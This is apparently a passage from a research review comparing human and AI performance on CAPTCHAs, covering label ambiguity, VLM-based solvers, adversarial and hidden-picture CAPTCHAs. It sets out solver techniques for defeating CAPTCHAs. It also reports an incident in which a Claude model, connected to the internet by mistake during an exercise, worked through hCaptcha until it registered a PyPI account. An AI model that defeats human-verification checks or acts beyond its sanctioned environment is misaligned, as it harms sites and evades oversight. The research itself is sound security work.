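Lower is better. The score rises steeply when the network gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. Here are three possible sets of probabilities for the picture that people split 70 to 30:

| Network's probabilities | Top answer matches the majority | Score against the soft label | Score against the hard label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | Yes | 1.39 | 0.01 |
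| Cat 0.70, dog 0.30 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Cat 0.40, dog 0.60 | No | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The first network ranks best when scored against the hard label but worst when scored against the soft one. Training on hard labels rewards confidence in a single label, even for images that people label differently.

Peterson and colleagues tested eight network designs. They first trained them in the ordinary way, then trained them further on some of the 10,000 images, using either hard or soft labels, and scored them on the rest. The scores against people's votes for four of the designs were:

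| Network | Ordinary training | Further training on hard labels | Further training on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| ResNet, "preact" version | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A network that reproduced people's votes perfectly would still score about 0.17, not zero, because the votes themselves are split. This estimate is based on the average disagreement that *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports for the same votes. Soft labels brought the networks much closer to that limit without reducing their accuracy. A network can therefore learn to predict how people will split on a new picture, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to.

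The CIFAR-10 images differ from those in most CAPTCHAs. Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because their low resolution makes people's answers vary, so some of the disagreement comes from lost detail and would disappear if the images were sharper.

### Whether models hesitate where people differ

Singh and Pakrashi asked whether ordinary classifiers are less confident on images that people label differently. They trained eight networks of three types on CIFAR-10 and compared the networks' outputs with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. All eight networks chose the same label for 83.5% of images, while people were unanimous on 35.7%.

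This gap is less impressive than it looks, because about 51 people have far more chances to disagree than eight networks. If each person independently chose a wrong label 2% of the time, 51 people would be unanimous on 35.7% of images (0.98⁵¹), which is exactly the share observed. Eight such people would be unanimous on 85%, slightly more often than the networks. Real mistakes aren't spread this evenly, but the calculation shows that an image isn't necessarily ambiguous just because 51 people weren't unanimous about it, and that their lack of unanimity is only weak evidence that it is.

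Their second set of pictures, FER+, allows a better comparison because the panels of people and networks are close in size. It contains small greyscale photographs of faces, and up to ten people judged which of eight emotions each face showed. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the faces and the networks on 56.3%. The networks therefore agreed with one another on many pictures that divided people, at least when the question was as subjective as a facial expression.

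The researchers also ranked the images by how much people disagreed and by how unsure each network was. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.35 for CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 for the faces. Chance votes probably lowered the CIFAR-10H correlations. On most of the images that people didn't label unanimously, only one or two people dissented, and no network could be expected to predict a single stray vote.

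A solver that skips the pictures it is least sure about would avoid few ambiguous ones. Singh and Pakrashi kept only the CIFAR-10H images on which the networks' average confidence was above 0.95. This left 84% of the images, and people's average disagreement fell by only about a quarter.

This unjustified confidence does not harm a solver as long as the reference answer matches the majority's. The networks were unanimous on 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed, and most of the networks were wrong on only eight of these, judged by the reference answers. On these images, the networks answered almost exactly as the imaginary program that always gives the majority's answer would.

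### Vision-language models and the spread of answers

In the tests so far, vision-language models haven't reflected people's differences any better, even though they have seen far more varied pictures and text. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave 13 of these models 225 photographs, each with a sentence. The models had to decide whether each photograph made its sentence true, made it false or left the matter open. Five people answered each item, and the same five also judged a version in which a written caption replaced the photograph.

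The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from the people's votes by adding up the differences for the three answers and halving the total. If people split 70 to 30 and a model is certain of the majority answer, the distance is 0.3. The lowest average distance for any model was 0.39 for photographs and 0.19 for captions.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of how people label an item. If an item splits people 70 to 30, two panels of five would differ by 0.22 on average. On photographs, the models differed from people by well over that amount, even though people were unanimous on 92 of the 225 photographs, where two panels should hardly differ.

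A program gains from siding with the majority only if it can predict the majority answer, and these models often couldn't. The most accurate one matched the majority answer for 61.8% of the photographs, while the published counts imply that one of the five people matched the majority of the other four about 74% of the time, if ties count as half. The models did worst on sentences that the photograph contradicted.

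All 13 models were fairly small, with publicly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so leading commercial models might do better. Riedler and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Lan, Frassinelli and Plank on models that answer questions about pictures. Even the best of those models also struggled to approximate the spread of people's answers.

### Carelessness or real disagreement

A serious objection to treating a 70–30 split as ambiguity is that the 30% may not have been paying attention. If so, the majority is right, and a program that always matches it really is more accurate than people.

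Carelessness explains some dissent, but several findings suggest it can't explain all of it. Peterson and colleagues showed every participant an obvious picture after every 20 images and removed the 14 of 2,571 people who got more than a quarter of these wrong. If the rest mislabeled 2% of images by accident, an image would get about one wrong vote out of 51, and a split of 36 to 15 would almost never occur.

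Three people per image, as in the studies of distorted text, are too few to show whether an image is ambiguous. If 70% of people would give an image one label and 30% another, three people would still all agree 37% of the time, and the image would look clear. If one of the three disagreed, that person could have been careless or could have sincerely seen the image differently.

Singh and Pakrashi found that when people disagreed about a CIFAR-10H image, they tended to split between similar animals, such as cat and dog or deer and horse. Stray clicks can't be the main cause, because the positions of the ten buttons varied between participants, and a stray click would have landed on "ship" as often as on "dog". Haste could still be the main cause, since someone in a hurry could mistake a cat for a dog.

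In the soft-label experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained some networks on each image's own votes and others on the average votes for the whole class, so that every cat had the same soft label. The networks trained on class averages were worse at predicting people's votes on new images. VGG, for example, scored 0.42 with class averages and 0.34 with each image's own votes (lower is better). How people split over a picture must therefore depend partly on something visible in it, which wouldn't be true if the splits came only from random inattention.

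People can also disagree even when they are confident in their answers. Riedler and colleagues had participants explain every answer and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. For photographs, confidence averaged 5.4 when all five people agreed and 4.8 when they split three to two. People who were guessing or clicking through would be unlikely to rate their confidence so high or write explanations, though they might still be mistaken.

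The most direct way to separate the two causes is to show the same person the same picture again, after enough time or enough other pictures for the first answer to be forgotten. Three different situations can produce a 70–30 split, and they predict different results:

| Cause of the split | Same person agrees with their earlier answer | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a firm reading of the picture | 100% | 58% |
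| Everyone is unsure and picks the majority answer 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Everyone reads it the same way but slips 30% of the time | 58% | 58% |

If people who label the same image twice match their own earlier answers much more often than they match other people's, they have firm but different readings of it. Otherwise, they may be unsure or careless. A few clear images can help to distinguish the two, because only careless people mislabel those.

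None of these studies repeated the same picture in this way. The closest is a case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, in which annotators looked again at difficult photographs after the model GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own, so many of their first answers were not firm. But these pictures were unusually hard, and seeing another answer may have swayed the annotators, so people would probably change their minds less often about ordinary pictures.

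Beyer and colleagues handled unreliable raters with a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates each rater's error rate by comparing their answers with everyone else's, then gives more weight to the reliable raters. This corrects well for carelessness, but it assumes that each label is either right or wrong. Someone who consistently counts a motorcycle's rider as part of the motorcycle, when most people don't, would therefore look like a bad rater.

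Discussion can separate an oversight from a real difference of opinion. On Vasudevan and colleagues' panel, anyone in the minority could argue their case before the final vote, and sometimes one member had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. One classifier had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of taxis there with the same car model and style of number plate, and accepted the answer.

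## Vision-language models and people on newer puzzle types

Many newer CAPTCHAs require more than naming what a picture shows. The visitor may have to click the object below a certain letter, add up the values on dice or turn a photograph the right way up. A vision-language model can attempt these puzzles without special training, but to solve them it needs abilities that a grid of separate photographs barely tests.

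### What these puzzles add to classification

*VIPER Strike* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle that shows scattered objects and asks the visitor to click the capital form of the yellow lower-case letter. A solver has to find the yellow letter, read it as a q, find the capital Q and click it. A mistake at any of these four steps makes the answer wrong. If the solver gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it solves 66% of such puzzles (0.9⁴).

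Errors also compound in counting puzzles. A solver that reads each die correctly 95% of the time reads all five dice correctly only 77% of the time. Rotation puzzles are different because the answer is an angle, and a model can recognize a dog in a picture without being able to estimate how many degrees it is tilted.

*COGNITION* (2025) found that vision-language models already solved puzzles based on recognition, such as picking out an animal, but had low success rates on puzzles that required clicking things in order, placing a dot or counting dice. The written reasoning of GPT-5 and other models showed that they located objects imprecisely, mixed up which object was where, and miscounted.

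*Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (2026), by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences, reports some of the same faults in models solving puzzles from darknet sites. Pogorelec (2026) gives examples in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*. In one puzzle, coloured rings fill the screen and the visitor must click the one with a gap. A model correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area but couldn't give coordinates accurate enough to click it.

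In another puzzle, the solver must pick the squares that contain insects from a grid of nine. Grok, a model from xAI, found the insects but gave the middle-left square as number 5 instead of 4, and once answered "10". It was nearly perfect once the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem in writing before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all ten grids right, although the insects appeared in photographs, pixel art and stylised drawings.

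### Halligan: solving by trying and comparing

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Halligan, a general solver built around OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, Halligan interprets the instruction, identifies the parts it can click or move, and searches for the arrangement that fits best. GPT-4o evaluates the candidate arrangements by answering questions about them, ranking them or comparing them. In a rotation puzzle, for example, it picks which of several rotated pictures looks right instead of estimating an angle.

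Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges, or 60.7%, across 26 types from commercial services. The researchers sorted the 1,023 failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o misjudged the candidates | 47.7% |
| The answer was nearly right, such as a slider a few pixels off | 27.4% |
| An object-detection tool gave bad output | 21.3% |
| The program misunderstood the instruction | 3.6% |

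Misunderstood instructions therefore account for only about 37 of the 2,600 challenges. Halligan's other failures occurred because its visual perception or comparisons weren't precise enough. If every near miss had counted as correct, it would have solved 71%.

The 60.7% is an average over very different puzzles, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them. With about 100 challenges per type, even the score for a single type has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

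A later paper, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, reports that two models trained to solve CAPTCHAs slightly outperformed Halligan on average across the same 26 types. They were especially strong on reCAPTCHA v2, Geetest's slider and several Arkose puzzles. Halligan did clearly better on some rotation and pattern puzzles, including Baidu's rotation puzzle and Yandex's kaleidoscope, though it was slower and took more steps.

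Teoh and colleagues compare Halligan with people only on solving time. The range they give for people, 3.1 to 42 seconds, matches the one in the 2023 table by Searles and colleagues, so it probably comes from that study's participants, who solved different puzzles.

### CAPTURE: 25 types and eleven models

Zhang and Zhou (2025) report human and model scores for each puzzle type in *CAPTURE*. They collected 61,464 CAPTCHAs of 25 types from 31 providers. An older vision-language model drafted the reference answers, and 25 people corrected them. The same people then solved all 25 types "under real-world conditions". Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 received each picture with a one-line request to solve it.

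Averaged over the 25 types, people scored 96.5% and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 47%. The gap varied enormously:

| Puzzle | People | Best model | Average of eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed words | 99.8% | 95.3% | 84.0% |
| Nine separate photographs | 93.6% | 97.5% | 49.3% |
| One photograph cut into sixteen | 96.5% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 91.3% | 95.2% | 74.9% |
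| Adding up dice | 96.8% | 94.7% | 49.8% |
| Turning a picture upright | 95.7% | 31.6% | 12.0% |
| Sliding a piece into place | 99.7% | 28.9% | 10.8% |
| Five in a row, on a small board | 98.7% | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Jigsaw | 87.8% | 5.3% | 1.0% |

The best model scored higher than people on only two of the 25 types, spatial reasoning and separate photographs, and neither lead is reliable. Most of the models' scores are multiples of 1/21 or 1/38, so each model probably attempted only 20 to 40 challenges of each type, not the thousands in the collection. The 95.2% for spatial reasoning is 20 correct answers out of 21, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 90.5%, below people's score.

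The models averaged about 50% on the dice puzzle, which is about what random guessing would score, because the researchers turned the puzzle into a yes-or-no question about whether the dice added up to a given number. Guessing works less often on Arkose's website, where the visitor has to find the matching picture among several.

The slider scores aren't directly comparable either. The models couldn't move the slider, so they described where it should go, and the researchers scored the description. When Zhang and Zhou cropped the instruction out of the picture, had the models read it again and asked them to describe the image first, the average slider score rose from 10.8% to 80.3%. Such a large increase suggests that the original prompt limited the score more than the models' vision did. Even the higher score doesn't show that the models could have placed the piece to within a few pixels.

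The same changes raised the average score on 24 of the 25 types, but people still scored far higher on most of them. The models' average reached 45.7% for turning a picture upright and 12.4% for the jigsaw. Nearly all the models had treated the sixteen tiles of the cut-up photographs as nine, and their average on that type rose only to 34.5%.

The human figures are also hard to interpret. People's 96.5% on cut-up photographs is far above the 73.5% that two people scored in *CaptchaArena*, where an answer had to match the marked tiles exactly. Zhang and Zhou report that some puzzles often took their testers several attempts, but they don't say whether a success on a later attempt counted. The testers had also seen many of these puzzles while correcting the labels. Their lead on jigsaws and board games is much too large for these problems to explain, but a lead of a few points might not be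 real.

### Ten people and a program on the same puzzles

Qi and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison between a program and people. They used puzzles from six services, most of which show solid shapes, letters or digits with an instruction such as "Please click on the object directly below the letter 'T'". The program attempted 1,000 challenges from each service. Ten people each solved 100 challenges per service, drawn at random from the same collection. An annotator had marked one correct region in each picture, and an answer counted as correct if the click fell inside it.

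Their program, VIPER, splits the work between two models. A detector lists every object in the picture with its shape, colour, direction and position. The program then discards the objects that don't fit the instruction. If the instruction includes "below the T", it finds the T, moves a fixed distance down from its centre and checks which object is there. GPT-4o then chooses one of the remaining objects.

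The researchers also tested GPT-4o without this help, and with the detector's full list but none of the later steps.

| Service | People | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the full list | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTT (Tencent) | 87.6% | 31.4% | 75.8% | 97.3% |
| Geetest | 90.7% | 26.8% | 61.8% | 86.5% |
| NetEase | 95.1% | 16.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% |
| DingXiang | 95.4% | 24.9% | 74.0% | 91.5% |
| Shumei | 93.2% | 7.1% | 77.1% | 98.5% |
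| Xiaodun | 91.8% | 11.0% | 62.3% | 92.6% |
| Average | 92.3% | 19.6% | 69.6% | 93.2% |

VIPER and people scored about the same on average, but the gap between them varied by service. Judging by the spread among the ten people's scores, chance would typically move each gap by about one point. VIPER was therefore ahead on VTT and Shumei, and people were ahead on Geetest and DingXiang. People were probably ahead on NetEase too, and the two were about level on Xiaodun.

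Qi and colleagues rated VTT the hardest service, with 10 to 20 objects in each picture, and people scored lowest on it. VIPER's accuracy didn't fall in the same way. Its detector lists every object however crowded the scene is, whereas a person may settle on the first object that seems to fit.

Where VIPER did worse than people, Qi and colleagues mainly blame ambiguous questions that fit more than one object. People could guess from context which one was meant, but VIPER followed the wording strictly. If they are right, people's lead on Geetest and DingXiang came partly from agreeing with the annotator, as with the images whose labels people disagree about.

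GPT-4o scored low without help mainly because it had trouble giving accurate click coordinates. Shumei's pictures contain six objects, so clicking one at random would be right 17% of the time. GPT-4o scored 7%, so many of its clicks must have missed every object. With a list of coordinates to choose from, it scored 77%.

The researchers trained VIPER's detector on labelled pictures from all six services, though they needed only 1,200 pictures in total, including those held back for testing. So the fair comparison with a person new to the puzzle is GPT-4o alone, and people scored more than 70 points higher. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

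The human participants were student and staff volunteers at a university, aged 20 to 35. Qi and colleagues warn that this group may not represent other users. Older people, or those less used to computers, might well score lower, which would put VIPER ahead.

The researchers also tried to make the instructions harder, for example by replacing "red" with "scarlet" or "to the left of" with "not to the right of". With all their changes combined, VIPER's success rate fell from 93.6% to 85.2%. They didn't test the new wording on people, so nobody knows whether it would hinder people as much as it hindered VIPER.

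### A model that overruled a correct answer

A detector helps only if the model uses its output. The Bern researchers tested this with a rotation puzzle in which the visitor turns a disc cut from a photograph until it matches the ring around it. The site accepts only eight angles, 45 degrees apart. A simple script the researchers wrote, using image-matching methods that predate modern AI, solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each.

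Without the script, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of the ten. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each, about what guessing would give. Gemini wasn't guessing, since a guesser would get seven or more right in only about one of every 25,000 tests.

The researchers then let the models call the script. GPT-4o and Grok returned the script's answers unchanged and scored 100%. Gemini sometimes replaced them with its own, which lowered its score by a fifth. In one puzzle, the disc lined up best at about 129 degrees, so the script correctly chose 135, the nearest angle the site accepted. Pogorelec reports that Gemini judged this result slightly off and replaced it.

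Gemini correctly described the picture as still a few degrees out, but wrongly counted this as evidence against the answer, since none of the eight permitted angles could have lined the disc up perfectly.

These results don't show that models should always defer to a tool, because the script made no mistakes on the ten puzzles and checking its answers could only lower accuracy. If the script had been wrong on three puzzles, GPT-4o and Grok would have repeated all three errors, while a model that checked might have caught some. Ten puzzles are also too few to estimate how often Gemini would overrule a correct answer.

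### Two single runs from September 2026

In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) compared two reports and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game parodying CAPTCHAs. In the other, a Claude model repeatedly searched the same pictures for the one mismatched shape until the challenge expired.

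The game report comes from unofficial posts, and Schneier gives neither the time the run took nor the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because players can retry. A model with a 60% chance of solving a level on each try would finish all 48 levels in about 61% of games if it had five tries per level. With one try per level, it would need to be right 98.6% of the time to have an even chance of finishing.

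The game's tasks include playing noughts and crosses, searching a crowded picture and parking a car, so the run shows that GPT-6 Astra can do much more than label photographs. But the levels may not have been new to it. Bonte (2025) had linked to the game a year earlier, and Prima Games' *How to Beat I'm Not a Robot* explains every level.

People can find the game hard too. One of Schneier's readers couldn't get past level 4, where players must select the squares with a vegetable. Another found by trial and error that the game accepted the carrot, the onion and the corn.

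Stronger evidence about GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people have also played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. These games aren't CAPTCHAs, but the result makes the 48 levels less surprising.

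Anthropic gave the first-hand account of the Claude run and published the transcript. During a cybersecurity exercise that was connected to the internet by mistake, Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an account on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Capelouto (2026) writes in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the CAPTCHA stumped the model, but Anthropic reports that the model eventually registered.

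InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the model read a distorted-text CAPTCHA correctly but then spent a long time on hCaptcha puzzles that asked for the odd animal out, comparing nearly identical crocodiles and frogs. After it had learned to solve them, the service still kept refusing its answers because the model reasoned for more than two minutes and the challenge expired, but it passed once it worked faster.

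The two reports don't contradict each other, since they concern different models on different puzzles under different time limits. The run in the transcript ended in success, which shows that the model can solve the puzzle but not how often it will. A single failure would have shown even less about its ability. The transcript also shows that some refusals happened because the model was too slow, not because it misread the picture.

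### Time per challenge

The average time per correct answer combines speed and accuracy. A solver that takes *t* seconds per attempt and is right with probability *q* needs 1/*q* attempts on average, or *t*/*q* seconds, for each correct answer. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the service allows unlimited retries.

| Solver and puzzle | Accuracy | Seconds per attempt | Seconds per correct answer |
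|---|---|---|---|
| People, VTT | 87.6% | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| VIPER with GPT-4o, VTT | 97.3% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o alone, 100 visual reasoning puzzles | 31% | 3.6 | 11 |
| Halligan, 26 types | 60.7% | about 11 | about 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, rotation | 70% | 67 | 96 |
| Script, rotation | 100% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

GPT-4o alone is far less accurate than people, but it answers so quickly that, by retrying, it would need only about three seconds more than they do for each correct answer. A service can prevent this by limiting retries. Halligan's time is approximate because it adds the median for working out a solution (4.5 seconds) to the median for carrying it out (6.3 seconds). *Robot Visions* gives Halligan's cost as $0.024 per challenge, which works out at about four cents per correct answer.

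The formula fails when a challenge expires, because a late answer doesn't count, even if it is correct. Roundtable found that GPT-5's long reasoning led to repeated timeouts on reCAPTCHA. GPT-5 succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem with reCAPTCHA's cut-up photographs.

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve the answer. On the insect grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% at both its low and normal reasoning settings, but took 6.2 seconds at the low setting and 49.4 seconds at the normal one. Grok, however, needed its reasoning mode to number the squares correctly. The best setting therefore depends on the puzzle, and a solver that always reasons at length will fail some challenges it could have passed.

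A website can't rely on a short time limit to keep programs out. VIPER averages about five seconds, but people in the 2023 study took as long as 42 seconds on average to solve some of Arkose's puzzles, so a limit much below a minute would turn away many visitors.

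## Pictures made to be read by people and missed by machines

CAPTCHA designers can also try to make pictures that are hard only for programs. They can change the pixels of an ordinary picture to mislead a neural network but not a person. They can also hide a word or an animal in the overall layout of a scene, where people notice it but programs describe only the scene. Both methods have reduced some programs' accuracy to zero or nearly zero, but fairly simple countermeasures restored much of the lost accuracy.

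### Pixel changes aimed at a network

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture that someone has calculated to make a neural network answer wrongly. The designer takes a network like the one a solver might use and works out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The simplest method then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

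changed picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If changing any one of them by one level shifted the network's score for "bus" by 0.00001, changing them all by four levels, each in whichever direction lowers the score, would lower it by about 6. Four-level changes in random directions would typically shift it by less than 0.02, because they mostly cancel out. Real networks do more than add up pixel values, but this is roughly why calculated noise does far more harm than random noise of the same strength.

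Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, explain that adversarial CAPTCHAs appeal to designers because ordinary distortion makes CAPTCHAs harder for people as well as programs. They also cite a 2014 post on Google's security blog that is probably the source of the 33% human score discussed earlier. Xu and colleagues say that people and the network read the same texts, but they don't report how Google scored the answers.

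Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, altered their pictures as strongly as they thought people would tolerate, so the pictures don't look exactly like the originals. Someone attacking a neural network usually wants such changes to be invisible, but a CAPTCHA designer has no need to hide them.

### What the changes cost people

Shi and colleagues tested 125 volunteers, most of them on smartphones. The text CAPTCHAs were strings of handwritten digits. In the picture task, volunteers saw one photograph and had to pick, from ten others, one that showed the same kind of thing.

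| Task | Unchanged | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Six digits | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| Matching photographs | 80.0% | 79.2–81.6% |

The researchers conclude that the perturbed versions are about as usable as the originals. On four-digit CAPTCHAs, however, people's failure rate rose from 7.2% to 12%, an increase of two-thirds. Each percentage for the text CAPTCHAs comes from 625 answers, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The true increase may be larger, because everyone did the unchanged version first and had practised before seeing the perturbed one.

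Perturbing photographs did not measurably worsen people's performance at any of the five strengths tested, although practice could have hidden a small effect. People took an average of 19.7 seconds to match the unchanged photographs and 11.5 seconds to match the most strongly perturbed ones, which they saw later.

In *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) mixed some pixels of a wrong character into each right one, then added a perturbation of up to a tenth of the brightness range. Mechanical Turk workers read 91.25% of 400 four-character strings correctly, taking 8.5 seconds each.

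Shao and colleagues compare this with 89.8% for ordinary CAPTCHAs in another study. That comparison can't show how the perturbation affected people's accuracy, because nobody read the same strings without it. They had also left out seven easily confused characters, including 0, O and o, which would have raised the score. Of the remaining characters, people had the most trouble with lower-case l, which they read correctly only 81.25% of the time and otherwise usually mistook for an i.

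### How solvers recover

Perturbed text works well against a solver that hasn't been trained on it. In the 2019 study, a network that read 95.9% of unchanged four-digit strings read none of the perturbed ones. After the researchers retrained it on perturbed examples made using other networks, it read 28.4% of the perturbed strings. Its accuracy rose to 48.6% when the training examples also included some made using the same network as the CAPTCHAs.

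People were still far ahead at 88.0%, but the solver's 28.4% is well above the 5% at which von Ahn and colleagues consider a CAPTCHA broken.

The 2021 text was harder for machines to read. The most successful retrained network read 17.7% of single characters correctly, which works out at about one four-character string in 1,000. Shao and colleagues didn't test any vision-language models, and their networks had only 2,750 training examples, compared with millions for Goodfellow and colleagues' network.

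Shi and colleagues didn't retrain solvers on perturbed photographs, because it would have taken too much computing power. Salman and Bicakci did this retraining in 2026 with reCAPTCHA pictures. They attacked the classifier that Plesner and colleagues had published, changing each colour value by at most 4 of its 255 levels, and its accuracy on single pictures fell from 83.1% to 0%.

On the same pictures, the accuracy of the vision-language model in their solver fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%. Their abstract describes the model as untouched, which is a slight exaggeration, but perturbing pictures in this way would have given a website little protection against it.

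This is probably because the perturbation exploited the weaknesses of one particular network, and the vision-language model has a different design and training. Such models may still be vulnerable. Salman and Bicakci assumed that the website didn't know the solver contained one, so none of the perturbations targeted it.

The researchers also had the vision-language model label the perturbed pictures, then retrained the classifier on those labels, including the wrong ones. Retraining on about 1,800 pictures raised the classifier's accuracy on perturbed pictures from 0% to 57%, and using about 10,800 raised it to 65%. However, its accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell from 83% to 73%.

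Salman and Bicakci then simulated a year in which the website recalculated its perturbations every month. Some months' perturbations cut the classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, but after retraining it recovered each time, to an average of between 60% and 64%. The researchers didn't show these pictures to people, though a change of four levels is probably hard to notice.

### Targets that only the whole picture shows

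Hidden pictures, by contrast, don't require the designer to know anything about the solver's network. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,813 pictures in twelve families. It is named after Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive separate parts as a whole.

The families fall into four kinds, two of which are reification and emergence. Reification means completing something partly shown, such as Chinese text with some strokes covered or an idiom whose characters have been fused into one. Emergence means combining scattered parts. Examples include animals drawn in keyboard symbols, animals reduced to sparse black-and-white patches, the coloured-dot plates that opticians use to test colour vision, and phrases split between letters and their shadows, such as "break" in front and "the ice" in the shadow.

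Invariance means recognising something despite a transformation, such as reading mirrored text or identifying a well-known person in an abstract portrait. Multistability means that a picture can be read in two ways. In one example, a bench stands under cherry blossom, and the white ornaments on it spell "Faith". An image generator produced these scenes around a template of a word or an animal.

Each of the eleven models received every picture once, with a hint about how the picture worked. For hidden words, the hint was to view the whole image as if from a distance or while squinting. An answer counted only if it named the complete target, so even a perfect description of the bench scored zero. The table gives the average score for each kind of picture. People's averages were calculated from their scores for the individual families.

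| Kind | Examples | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reification | Covered or fused characters | 56% | 10% |
| Emergence | Symbol drawings, patches, dots, shadows | 71% | 36% |
| Invariance | Mirrored text, abstract portraits | 47% | 16% |
| Multistability | Words, phrases and animals hidden in scenes | 84% | 6% |

Averaged over the twelve families, the models scored 18.68% and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%, compared with 66.43% for seven people. The models averaged 78.39% on ordinary photographs of animals, so an inability to recognise animals doesn't explain their low scores.

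The seven people each answered 60 pictures from a sample of 120, giving only 35 answers per family. Three of the models also took one of these 60-picture tests, with the same questions and scoring. They scored between 18% and 30%, compared with 66.67% for the two people who took it.

The choice of pictures favoured people. Pu and colleagues removed pictures in which people couldn't recognise the target, but none for being too hard for models. This makes sense for a CAPTCHA, since a website would do the same, but the gap between people and models therefore overstates how much better people are in general at seeing a picture as a whole.

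Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o named 47% of the animals drawn in symbols, while the later GPT-5.5 named 1%. Pu and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off models that reason at length before answering, but they don't report whether this happened.

### Sixteen grids, four different results

Pu and colleagues then turned four of the families into a CAPTCHA. Each challenge showed nine tiles, and the solver had to select every one that contained a named target, such as a hidden zebra. Two to four tiles were correct, and an answer had to include all of them and no others. Seven people and three models each attempted 16 challenges, four from each family.

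People solved 66.07% and the models 20.83%. These averages conceal very different results:

| Family | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in sparse black-and-white patches | 57.14% | 83.33% |
| Animals drawn in keyboard symbols | 78.57% | 0% |
| Words hidden in scenes | 96.43% | 0% |
| Animals hidden in scenes | 32.14% | 0% |

The models succeeded only on the black-and-white animals, where they did better than people. GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.7-Plus solved all four of these challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved two. With only 12 attempts by models and 28 by people, the lead could be due to chance, but the models also did better in the larger test, where they named 77% of the black-and-white animals on average, compared with 71% for people.

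Pu and colleagues suggest that models do well on these pictures because the pictures lack fine texture but keep the animal's outline. Six of the eleven models scored higher on them than on ordinary photographs. In the pictures with hidden words, by contrast, the fine detail forms a convincing scene of its own. GLM-5V-Turbo described the letters of "Faith" as ornate objects resembling chess pieces.

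Hidden words are the only family that looks promising as a CAPTCHA. People failed only one of their 28 attempts at these. The models failed the hidden-animal grids, but so did most people. People had recognised 80% of the hidden animals in the naming test, but a grid requires nine correct decisions, so even 88% accuracy per tile gives a pass rate of only 32%.

The 0% result overstates how secure the symbol drawings are, because the three models in the grid test had scored only 0% to 1% on them in the naming test. GPT-4o, which had scored 47% in the naming test, wasn't included. If it recognised each matching tile with that probability and never selected a wrong one, it would solve about 11% of challenges with three matching tiles.

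There were also too few attempts to show that programs would rarely pass. The three models failed all 36 attempts, excluding those on the black-and-white animals. A program that passes 5% of the time would have about a 16% chance of failing 36 times in a row. Only 12 of the attempts were on hidden words, and the same program would have a 54% chance of failing all of those.

### IllusionCAPTCHA and its four answers

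Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) built an earlier CAPTCHA, *IllusionCAPTCHA*, that hid a word or a familiar image by blending it into a generated scene, such as a forest. They made 50 versions of each picture and kept the one least similar to the original image, assuming it would be hardest for a program.

Ten people identified 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the hidden images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified none in 30 pictures.

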